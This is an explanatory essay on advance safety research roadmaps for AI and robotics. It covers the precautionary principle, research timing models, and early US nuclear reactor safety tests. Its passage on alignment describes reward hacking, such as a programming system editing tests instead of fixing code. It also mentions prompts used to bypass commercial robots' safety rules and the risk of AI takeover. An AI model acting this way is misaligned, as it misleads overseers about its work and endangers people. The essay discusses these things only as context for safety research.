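# Advance research roadmaps as a precaution against AI and robotics risks

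## What an advance research roadmap is

An advance research roadmap is a plan of safety research that scientists publish before a technology has caused the harms they want to prevent. Gianmarco Veruggio of the Scuola di Robotica, a robotics school in Genoa, made an early argument for one in robotics at a workshop on robot ethics in Barcelona in April 2005. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) observed that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethical consequences of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events". The shocked public in many countries had then called for the applications to be halted or strictly controlled. Veruggio expected people to share the new century with intelligent machines, and wanted roboticists to take up the ethics of their field before similar events forced them to.

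Veruggio worried about the field as well as the people a robot might hurt, because a frightened public may stop useful work along with harmful work. Veruggio and Operto (2006) made the same case in *Roboethics* and added that precaution should not paralyse science. In the 2005 talk, Veruggio names no particular event in either of the older fields. His argument also assumes that early research would have found the right dangers and that somebody would have acted on the findings.

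Advance research is safety research that begins before the harm occurs, unlike reactive research, which begins after a failure has shown the need for it. A roadmap here is a published plan that names research questions and gives reasons why they matter. It may be titled an "agenda", "priorities" or a "consensus".

Plenty of documents with "roadmap" on the cover are something else. EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, produced one that set out the opportunities for building and using advanced robots over 20 years, the obstacles in the way and a draft timetable. That is a capability plan: its readers want to know how to make the machines work. (EURON also paid for the Roboethics Roadmap of 2006, which Veruggio coordinated through the Scuola di Robotica.)

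A roadmap is a commitment to find out particular facts in a sensible order, whereas a forecast is an estimate of what will happen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe possible futures for 2030 in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) stalls, continues or speeds up sharply, and they deliberately recommend no policy. A roadmap needs some forecast of this kind as well as a research plan. A US expert committee explained the difference well when it reviewed federal plans for research into the hazards of nanotechnology. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, milestones lay out actions that people can track and will have to change, and do not hold researchers to predictions.

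Technical standards and laws come later than a roadmap. A standard sets what a product must do to pass, and a law requires people to comply. Both work badly when nobody knows how to test for safety, which is often the case with robots run by modern AI. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, find that existing robot regulations suit these machines poorly because their great autonomy and continued learning disrupt the usual methods of testing and assurance. A roadmap can list the missing test as a research question, but it cannot require anyone to run the test.

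### From hazard to revision

A roadmap protects people only if a chain of other work holds. The chain has seven links, and each can break.

1. Researchers identify the hazards. They may overlook the one that matters, or picture it in a form it never takes.
2. They choose priorities. If they rank nothing, funders can pick whatever they already liked.
3. They publish the document. It may turn out to be an inventory of projects already under way.
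4. Governments, companies or charities assign money and people. They may endorse the plan warmly and budget nothing for it.
5. The researchers produce results. The studies can succeed on their own terms and still leave the original question open.
6. Developers and regulators use the results in designs and rules. Often nothing compels them to, and the safer design may cost more.
7. The authors revise the document. If nobody has the duty or the authority to do so, the plan ages while the technology moves on.

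The nanotechnology review found several of these breaks in one document, a research strategy that eighteen US agencies had drawn up in 2008 after cutting a list of 75 priorities to 25. The committee could not tell how the agencies had chosen the 25 or which mattered most. It found no clear goals, no estimate of the money required, and no person or organisation responsible for the outcome. The agencies had counted 246 existing projects as evidence of progress, though most of these concerned basic nanoscience or new applications. William Kojola, an industrial hygienist at the AFL-CIO union federation, told the committee that the projects looked "cobbled together to look like a strategy". The committee did credit the agencies with coordinating their work and avoiding some duplication, though that achieves much less than a plan would.

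Britain got further in this process. Two learned academies reported on nanotechnology's hazards and knowledge gaps in 2004. The government responded in 2005 with 19 research objectives and ways to fund them. Its science advisers reviewed progress two years later, and the government issued a revised report within the year. The National Academies' *Elements of an Effective Nanotechnology Risk-Research Strategy* calls the British process a useful model but does not judge the research itself. The British case is therefore evidence that a plan can reach the revision stage, but we can't tell from it whether the plan made anyone safer.

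That last question is hard to answer for any advance roadmap. When research responds to an existing problem, its sponsors can count the fall in deaths or disease, but they can't count harms that never happen because the research came first. The committee chose to measure products of the research that plainly help to avoid harm, such as an instrument that could record a worker's exposure to airborne nanoparticles, with 2010 as the target date for its adoption. This makes progress visible, although putting an instrument on the market does not by itself keep workers' lungs healthy.

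### Weak and strong precaution

Writing a research plan before the evidence is available is one application of the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, under which states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective environmental protection where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

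This is a weak form of the principle. It removes an excuse for inaction but does not specify what anyone should do, except that the measure must be worth its cost. Lawyers sometimes read it as justifying restrictions without requiring them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 legal paper on AI regulation, describes this reading.

The strong form forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The Cato Institute's *The Paralyzing Principle* traces the strong form's first international recognition to the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities with poorly understood effects "should not proceed". The 1998 Wingspread statement is better known. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drafted it and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.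 Europe already handles some products this way. For most goods, consumers must demonstrate a danger, but EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. Veruggio and Operto quoted Wingspread's opening sentence to roboticists but ended the quotation before the sentence about the burden of proof.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form as "literally paralyzing" because it gives no direction at all. Refusing a technology also creates risks, so a rule against unproven risks forbids both the technology and the refusal. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle*, replies that the strong form never called for zero risk. On Sachs's reading, it requires firms to research the dangers of their products before harm occurs and to justify the risks they impose on others. Much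 of the dispute then becomes about who must do the advance research. Sachs's reply is most convincing where testers know what to test for. A regulator can ask a drug company for a clinical trial, but there is no accepted test for whether an AI system will ever act against its users, so requiring an AI company to prove that it never will comes close to a ban.

Philosophers have tried to make the precautionary principle exact by treating it as a decision rule, usually maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better. That choice looks overcautious if the good scenario has a probability of 0.99, since the options are then worth 6.99 and 14.90 on average. In 2006, Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet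 four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence; the decision-makers care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum; the rejected options include an unacceptable outcome; and the feared outcomes are realistic. Research can change whether the first and last conditions are met, because it may supply the missing probabilities or show that a feared outcome was never realistic.

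Commissioning research is one of the mildest precautions. The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle counted deciding to fund a research programme as a precaution itself. Stronger options include provisional limits, tighter controls and, in some cases, a total ban. Research doesn't force anyone to withdraw a product, and if the danger proves imaginary, society has lost only some money and researchers' time. Sunstein's objection therefore barely applies to it. Research also eases what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed.

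People disagree about how much attention distant dangers deserve. Under one of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, planning for AI risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Several researchers objected to this wording in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017). Patrick Lin, a philosopher, warned that multiplying a vast harm by a tiny probability can give a misleading result. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought effort should depend on how useful it is expected to be, because researchers have little to work on for some large risks. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, supported research on far-off systems but worried that it distracts from nearer ones, such as the automated trading program that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

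The larger weakness of research as a precaution is that it protects nobody while it is under way. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities keep provisional protections in place while the data are incomplete, continue the research, and then adjust the protections. A roadmap alone provides only the research. It can even become the kind of delay that Principle 15 condemns, because calling for more study is a respectable way to postpone a decision. Asbestos is the standard example. Regulators discounted the danger because they lacked proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) continues a series on such hazards, which began in 2001 with the question of whether authorities could have acted in time. More research would not have helped much where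 officials disregarded the warnings they already had.

### AI agents, alignment and robots

Many of the questions in AI roadmaps concern alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers and users may want different things, and Bengio and colleagues note that some people use the word for the values of a community or society. One alignment failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. For instance, a programming system might edit the tests instead of fixing the program. Alignment is difficult mainly because developers can rarely write down exactly what they want. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Conn in 2017 that "we are bad at specifying objectives and constraints for AI agents".

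An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction, such as creating files, operating websites or handing parts of the work to other agents. Agents have improved so quickly that plans about them become outdated within months. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

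Embodied AI is AI that acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle. Perlo and colleagues place it in the overlap between AI agents and classical robots. This excludes a factory arm, which has little autonomy, and a chatbot, which has no body. They concede that the term is partly marketing and that engineers have studied robot safety for decades. Embodied systems already drive cars, deliver parcels, patrol public spaces and help in elder-care homes, and in 2025 robots completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little prior information. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 works, describes a rapid move from the laboratory into open settings where mistakes are dangerous, and describes the safety research as in its infancy. *From bits to atoms* (2026) explains how a fault or cyberattack in a robot's software or cloud connection can lead to an injury.

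Some of these harms have already occurred. Perlo and colleagues cite reports of more industrial injuries after firms introduced AI-controlled robots, and experiments in which researchers used prompts to bypass commercial robots' safety rules. Research on those two problems is now reactive. Perlo and colleagues also list a coup carried out with robots as a possible danger, and research on that would still come in advance.

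## Why start before the first failure

Researchers who start work on a hazard early have more time to find a remedy, but they know less about what they are trying to prevent. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, weighed these two effects in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He was writing about risks that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, but most of his reasoning also applies to smaller hazards. He described one reason to wait and four to start early.

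### Ord's five factors

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. Early work loses value because nobody yet knows what form the threat will take. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew what mattered. If nearsightedness were the only consideration, an hour of work would be worth more the later it was done.

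Course setting is more valuable when done early. A field heading the wrong way gains more from changing direction now than in ten years, when more people and money will have gone to the wrong problem. Writing a roadmap is mostly course setting, and Ord counts his own essay as an example. Self-improvement is also useful for longer if it comes first. A student who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than one who takes it at 50. Ord also counts gains in an organisation's efficiency and political influence as self-improvement, as long as they last and need little upkeep.

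Ord uses "growth" to mean work that produces more workers or money later. Invested funds might double in two or three decades. An hour of recruiting might eventually produce a hundred hours of other people's work, although a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse.

Serial depth is the number of research stages that must be done one after another, however many people are available. Builders, for example, cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure of this factor. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how long a head start deep research would need.

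Ord then guessed that specific research on a risk in 2014 could plausibly have had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could plausibly have produced ten times as much value. Ord had no data for these multipliers, and they also relied on a timeline from a survey of 174 experts. The experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Ord therefore recommended focusing more on course setting, self-improvement and growth for a decade, and doing more of the specific research in the decades after.

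Ord made exceptions for some specific research, which he thought had to come early to find out whether a risk is credible, to earn the subject academic respect, and to give a young movement something concrete to gather around. He valued such work mainly for these side effects. A commenter replied in 2014 that hands-on research teaches things that planning cannot, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. The reply applies with some force to roadmaps, because roadmap writers who have tried none of the research are badly placed to judge which questions are answerable.

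The decade that Ord set aside for preparation ended in 2024. By his schedule, the balance should have shifted towards specific research by now. The forum that hosts the essay featured it again in January 2026, and an editor asked readers whether the community should have put more into growth at the expense of research. The few written answers were inconclusive, and even the firmest agreed only mildly.

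### Planning without a date

Ord later added a postscript with another reason for early research, which he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt and thought could have a large effect. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra hour of work will count for more. Early research is therefore a hedge against an early arrival. In that scenario, solving the easy problems now helps because later researchers won't come in time to solve them. If they do come in time, solving the easy problems first only leaves them the harder ones, and nothing is gained overall.

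Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the argument into a model. It compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years out. The model assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. An extra unit of work is then worth less in proportion to the total, which gives:

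value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the institute. The median estimates for the three terms were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so an extra hour of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario, even though the early scenario was much less likely. A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, at an exponential rate. It replaces the last two terms with the ratio of work already done on the two problems, which had a median estimate of 3. The product is then 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between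 the two results.

The inputs were weak. Eight people estimated the first ratio and five estimated each of the others. In the first model, soon-work is worth about an eighth as much as later-work if all three ratios are set to their lowest estimates, and about 150 times as much if they are set to their highest. The models aren't enough to determine what a funder should do, but they show that a low probability of early danger doesn't by itself justify ignoring it.

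That probability has since risen. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% range runs from three to a hundred years. The median is close to the earlier survey's 2040, though the two use somewhat different thresholds. But twelve years have passed since that survey, and AI before 2035 no longer looks like the outlier it did to Cotton-Barratt's colleagues. A higher first ratio proportionally raises the value of early direct work.

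Ord also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects it to last until the events are close, when only the bluntest responses will be left. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Ord thinks some people should still start slow projects, such as foundational research and the founding of new fields. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value this way. That loss would hardly matter if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as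 a quick one.

Others put more weight on the near term. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. The commenter expected work planned for a short deadline to remain fairly useful if the deadline slips, while work planned for a long deadline tends to be less useful if the deadline comes early. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) finds that, for reducing the risk of an AI takeover, people who can start direct research at once have most effect if advanced AI comes in the nearer part of a range of two to ten years. Funders have most effect if it comes in the further part, because new projects and researchers take time to put money to use. All of these sources favour starting work now, but they disagree about how long the projects should be.

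### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a remedy for some robot failure requires five one-year stages of research, done in sequence. The first failure has a 25% chance of happening in year 3, a 50% chance in year 6, and a 25% chance in year 10. People are exposed to the hazard from the first failure until the remedy is ready.

| First failure | Probability | Exposure if research starts after the failure | Exposure if it starts now | Exposure if it starts in two years |
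|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 25% | 5 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Year 6 | 50% | 5 years | 0 | 1 year |
| Year 10 | 25% | 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 5 years | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |

Research that starts after the first failure always leaves five years of exposure, even with ten times as many researchers. Research that begins now leaves half a year on average, a saving of 4.5 years, but only if it applies to the failure that actually happens. Otherwise the researchers have to start again and no time is saved. The expected saving is therefore 1.35 years if the research has a 30% chance of applying, and 0.45 years if it has a 10% chance. Even the smaller saving may be worth having if the research is cheap and the injuries are severe.

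Given this nearsightedness, one compromise is to wait two years, learn more and then begin. That saves 3.5 years instead of 4.5, so waiting is better if it raises the roadmap's chance of applying by more than a relative 29% or so, for instance from 30% to 39%. Two years of watching a fast-moving technology could easily raise it that much.

Another compromise is to do only the general stages now. Suppose the first two stages, perhaps the measuring instruments and test methods, have an 80% chance of being useful whatever form the failure takes. If they are useful, having them ready cuts the later exposure from five years to three, so the expected reduction is 1.6 years. This is more than the 1.35 years expected from finishing a specific remedy with a 30% chance of applying, and it takes less work. Ord made the same point about money, skills and influence, which hold their value because people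 can use them against whatever threat emerges.

If the first failure is irreversible, years of exposure no longer matter, because nobody is left to protect or the damage is permanent. The remedy has to be ready beforehand, so reactive research prevents nothing. Research that starts now finishes in year 5, in time for the 75% of cases where the failure comes in year 6 or year 10. If the research has a 30% chance of applying, it prevents the disaster 22.5% of the time, and if it has a 10% chance, 7.5% of the time. Research that starts in two years finishes in year 7, in time only for the 25% of cases where the failure comes in year 10. Waiting would have to triple the chance of applying, from 30% to 90%, to break even. The two general stages prevent nothing unless somebody completes the other three before the failure.

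Irreversibility therefore favours starting research early and finishing it, even if it is based on a guess that is probably wrong. The example optimistically assumes that people notice the first failure at once, which helps reactive research, and that developers adopt the remedy on the day it is ready, which helps both approaches.

### Changing a technology while it is still possible

Developers may be unable to adopt a remedy that comes late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know about a technology's bad effects, he argued, factories, habits and investments have grown up around it and made it hard to change.

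*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways round the Collingridge dilemma: keeping regulation agile enough to follow events, or trying to predict possible futures as early as possible. Advance research mostly takes the second approach, since it tries to produce the knowledge while a technology is still easy to change. Collingridge himself put little faith in forecasts. He preferred to keep technologies correctable, by favouring designs that people can monitor and alter and whose mistakes do little damage. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he never thought the dilemma insurmountable. A roadmap could serve his approach too, if it included research on how to keep a system easy to withdraw or repair as well as on which harms the system might cause.

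According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), policymakers who wait for fuller information about a complex system may find that their planned measure no longer works, because failures spread through it faster than anyone can respond. For example, a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool affects many firms at once.

In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher put a value on keeping options open when development, such as building over a wilderness, cannot be undone. Suppose a dam will bring a net gain of 100 if the valley turns out to have little value and a net loss of 80 if it turns out to be precious, with even odds. Building now is worth 10 on average, which is better than never building. If a survey next year will settle the valley's value, the planners can wait and build only in the good case. That is worth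 50 on average, minus the cost of the delay, so waiting is better unless the delay costs more than 40.

The gain in this example comes from the survey. Without it, the planners face the same gamble a year later and have lost a year's benefits. The argument therefore supports advance research and restraint together, and gives much less support to either alone. Research that finishes after an irreversible deployment comes too late to inform the decision, and people may learn little from a pause without research. A roadmap can arrange for the survey, but it can't stop anyone from building the dam in the meantime. The same logic applies to committing a whole safety budget to one remedy, which is risky because researchers can't get back the years they spend on it.

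### Studying a design that does not exist

Some prominent AI researchers have argued that early safety work is close to impossible. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The problem might well arise one day, but nobody had landed on Mars yet, and he saw no way to work on it productively. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more detailed case in 2024, comparing demands to control superhuman AI with a demand in 1925 for safe airliners that would carry hundreds of people across oceans at near the speed of sound. Engineers could not have made such aircraft safe before somebody invented the turbojet. Airliners became safe through decades of refinement, as engineers worked on real machines and their faults.

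This is the most extreme form of nearsightedness, in which early research is assumed to have almost no chance of applying to later systems. Ord's own observations give it some support. He points out that large language models did not exist nine years before his 2026 essay, so the systems of 2035 may differ from today's as much as today's do from those of 2017.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered the Mars comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His reply assumes that some hazards follow from a machine's purpose, whatever its design. Travellers to Mars will need air in any kind of ship, and a system that pursues a badly specified objective will cause trouble whether it runs on logic or on a neural network. Researchers can study such hazards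 in advance, though LeCun is right that they can't fix a fault in a particular engine before anyone has built it.

The objection no longer applies to much current work, though, because researchers can now study agents that complete a day's programming and robots that move among people. It still applies to systems much more advanced than these.

A newer argument for waiting assumes that AI will succeed. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on research strategy, begins with the shortage of people to answer the open questions about advanced AI. It expects AI to increase research capacity a hundredfold at some point, perhaps in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Work done today on a question that can wait until then may be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, so the essay argues that researchers should concentrate on decisions people will face sooner. It recommends postponing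 much of the work on aligning superintelligent systems, but still taking a brief first look at each question in case the increase in capacity never comes.

Ord accepted the reasoning but disputed its strength. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do a hundred times as much work on a question, research on it now loses about half its value. At a 90% chance, it loses about nine tenths. Since one project is often more than twice as good as another, a 50% chance should affect the choice between projects without ruling any out. Ord found it hard to go above 90%, because outside researchers might not have access to the best systems, ideas need time to spread before a decision, and AI might become good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work. One of the essay's authors thought that probabilities above 90% were often reasonable, because a technological leap large enough to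 raise these questions would probably also bring plenty of help in answering them.

Another commenter noted that strategy is almost pure thought, whereas other preparations, such as monitoring for new diseases, have delays that thinking cannot remove. Robot safety research largely has the same problem. A fast AI researcher can design a trial in minutes, but the robot must still work thousands of hours among people before anybody knows how often it hurts them. Serial depth matters more here than in Ord's 2014 account, because cheap AI labour removes other bottlenecks but not this one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that people cannot always leave challenges such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy to future AI systems.

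If AI does take over much of the research, unfinished plans may be useful in a way that Ord's essay did not consider. According to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, people could give capable AI systems even a hopelessly incomplete agenda to pursue. Without one, they would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study, which would be awkward if the question was whether to trust those systems.

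### Learning from failure

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, doubted that foresight makes people safer. *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, preventing the harms that people foresee, with resilience, absorbing and recovering from the harms they don't. He argued that planners can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and will probably miss the one that does. The resources they devote to imagined dangers can't go toward wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, which help against almost any danger. If nobody may try a technology until someone has guaranteed it against error, people never run the small trials that would reveal its dangers and benefits. On this view, a society that insists on safety in advance becomes poorer and more fragile.

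Adam Thierer applied similar thinking to digital technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He wanted experimentation to be allowed by default, with courts, consumer law and social adaptation dealing with harms as they appeared. He argued that basing policy on worst cases prevents the best outcomes from happening.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, updated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly, which would give people time to learn from failures. They favour resilience because it helps under many different forecasts, whereas a policy designed for one forecast may do harm if another proves right. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might reduce misuse but would create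 single points of failure.

Thierer objects mainly to making people seek permission, which an advance research plan doesn't do. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI risks, and they describe resilience as preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage. Such preparation requires research into which backups will work and how quickly operators can shut down a failing system. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international list of AI safety research priorities, accordingly makes resilience one of its pillars. Wildavsky's argument counts most against a plan that spends everything on a few vivid scenarios, and Ord's preference for general resources early on leads to much the same advice.

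The political philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power in 1980, argued that trial and error suits only cases where there is good reason to expect the errors to be small. People must also be able to see the error, trace its cause and correct it before the next one. A delivery robot that bumps into a pedestrian meets these conditions. A flaw that thousands of robots receive in the same overnight software update may not, because the same error can then occur in thousands of robots at once. Wildavsky granted that anticipation makes sense where people can predict a hazard and know what to do about it. In the hard cases, where they can do neither and the first error may be final, his approach offers no protection except general strength.

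The dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about how fast AI will progress. Ord warned in the interview with Wiblin that if AI made five years' progress in one, society could skip the kind of intermediate failures that taught it to handle cars and guns. If progress is gradual, researchers who respond to failures will have plenty of small ones to learn from. Nobody can be sure that progress will be gradual, which is a reason to fund some advance research as well as some reactive research.

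### The price of a false alarm

Cass Sunstein argues that precaution creates its own risks, and this applies to research too, though less strongly. Time spent studying robot coups is not available for studying crushed hands in warehouses. Published work on how to attack a system may help attackers, and some safety research makes AI more capable. Calls for more research can also be used to delay action, as they were with acid rain. Sunstein thinks precaution appeals to people partly because they judge a danger more likely when an example comes easily to mind, and neglect probability when the outcome is frightening. Both habits could distort a roadmap written before there is a record of failures to check it against.

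The usual reply is that these costs are small compared with the harm an unprepared society would suffer. Sunstein himself partly accepts this in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he defends a narrow precautionary principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people count the costs of the precautions. That is a fair test for an advance roadmap, and a modest research budget can pass it where a ban might fail.

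In the European Environment Agency's 2013 *Late lessons* volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four really were. These were the US response to swine flu in 1976 and the restrictions or warnings that followed fears about saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American corn. In the rest, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, the authorities had never regulated, or the critics had misdescribed the case.

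Four in 88 is about 5%, but Hansen and Tickner started with cases that somebody had already complained about, so the figure measures how accurate the complaints were, not how often warnings fail. Warnings that were forgotten because nothing came of them would not be in the sample. Their definition also excludes alarms that never led to regulation, although researchers may have spent years on them. Unsettled cases don't count as false alarms either, and some may stay unsettled because scientists lose interest in a substance once it is off the market. The review weakens the claim that authorities routinely regulate harmless things, but it doesn't estimate the chance that research on a predicted AI failure will apply, which the worked example depends on.

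The swine flu case shows how much the consequences of a false alarm depend on the response. American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people within a few months. The pandemic never came, and some of those people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Several scientists had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the flu began to spread. That would have cost money and proved unnecessary, but it would not have paralysed anyone.

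## Nuclear energy: safety research before and after the accidents

The United States has an unusually long record of safety research that began before the accidents it concerned. By 1953, four years before the country had a full-scale nuclear power station, American reactor engineers were already causing accidents on purpose to study them, although Veruggio named nuclear physics as a field that faced its consequences only under pressure. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, funded the engineers' work. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes how Congress in 1954 made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating the nuclear industry. This dual role led to much of what went wrong later.

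### Blowing up reactors in Idaho

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods slow this chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, while a coolant, usually water, carries away the heat. Engineers call a sudden surge of power an excursion. In the early 1950s they didn't know whether an excursion would reinforce itself, and most expected steam bubbles in the core to make a reactor erratic. Samuel Untermyer of Argonne National Laboratory instead expected boiling to stabilize the reactor by weakening the chain reaction, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium more readily.

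Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024) describes tests of whether boiling water would stop a runaway reaction in BORAX-I, a small reactor in an open tank in the Idaho desert. From May 1953, the team ran more than 200 experiments in 14 months. In some, they pulled out a control rod and let the reactor run away. Each time, the water boiled and stopped the reaction before the fuel plates were hot enough to melt.

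Dietrich's *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* reports that, after completing the programme, the team chose conditions that would destroy the reactor. On 22 July 1954 they ejected a control rod as forcefully as they could, and the reactor exploded with the force of three or four sticks of dynamite. Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, had expected a white cloud of steam but saw a black column of debris. The reactor could protect itself against moderate power surges, but a large enough surge destroyed it.

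The AEC then wanted to put small reactors on university campuses and needed to know how much power graduate students could safely control. It paid for a new series of tests, SPERT (Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests), and the first SPERT reactor was running by June 1955, eight or nine months after approval. In November 1962 the researchers deliberately destroyed a core. The power surge ended by itself, as expected, but about 15 milliseconds after its peak a pressure pulse wrecked the core. The researchers could not have told from the earlier, milder tests whether there was a threshold beyond which this would happen.

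SPERT's analysts sent their results to the AEC and to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, which used them in setting licence requirements. Advance research worked as intended here. The question was narrow, engineers could stage the accident, and a regulator was waiting for the answer.

Untermyer's result, that boiling slows the reaction, held for American water reactors, but relying on it at Chernobyl would have been dangerous. Bodanski (2004) lists two reactor accidents with a clearly identifiable loss of life, at Idaho Falls in 1961 and at Chernobyl in 1986, and both were power surges. At Idaho Falls, somebody lifted a control rod too far by hand, and three men died. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons, and its water mainly absorbed them, so boiling made the reaction faster.

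### Estimating the worst accident

In 1957 Congress asked how bad a reactor accident could be as it prepared the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability for an accident and promised government compensation beyond private insurance. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) estimated that the worst accident at a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the AEC polled experts on the odds of such an accident and settled on roughly one in a million per year for each reactor, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

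In 1964, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory began an update at a congressman's request. They found that an accident could do more harm than previously estimated because reactors had grown. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The scientists put the damage at $17 billion and thought an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. They assumed that every safety system failed, and they declined to estimate the probability of such an accident because they lacked data.

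The AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a reactor catastrophe. From records of about 1,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a catastrophe, the firm concluded with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. If the true rate were one in 500, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5%. Establishing a limit of one in a million in the same way would take three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 1,000 reactors running for 3,000 years. A second estimate, which relied on expert judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion, and the regulators considered both estimates useless.

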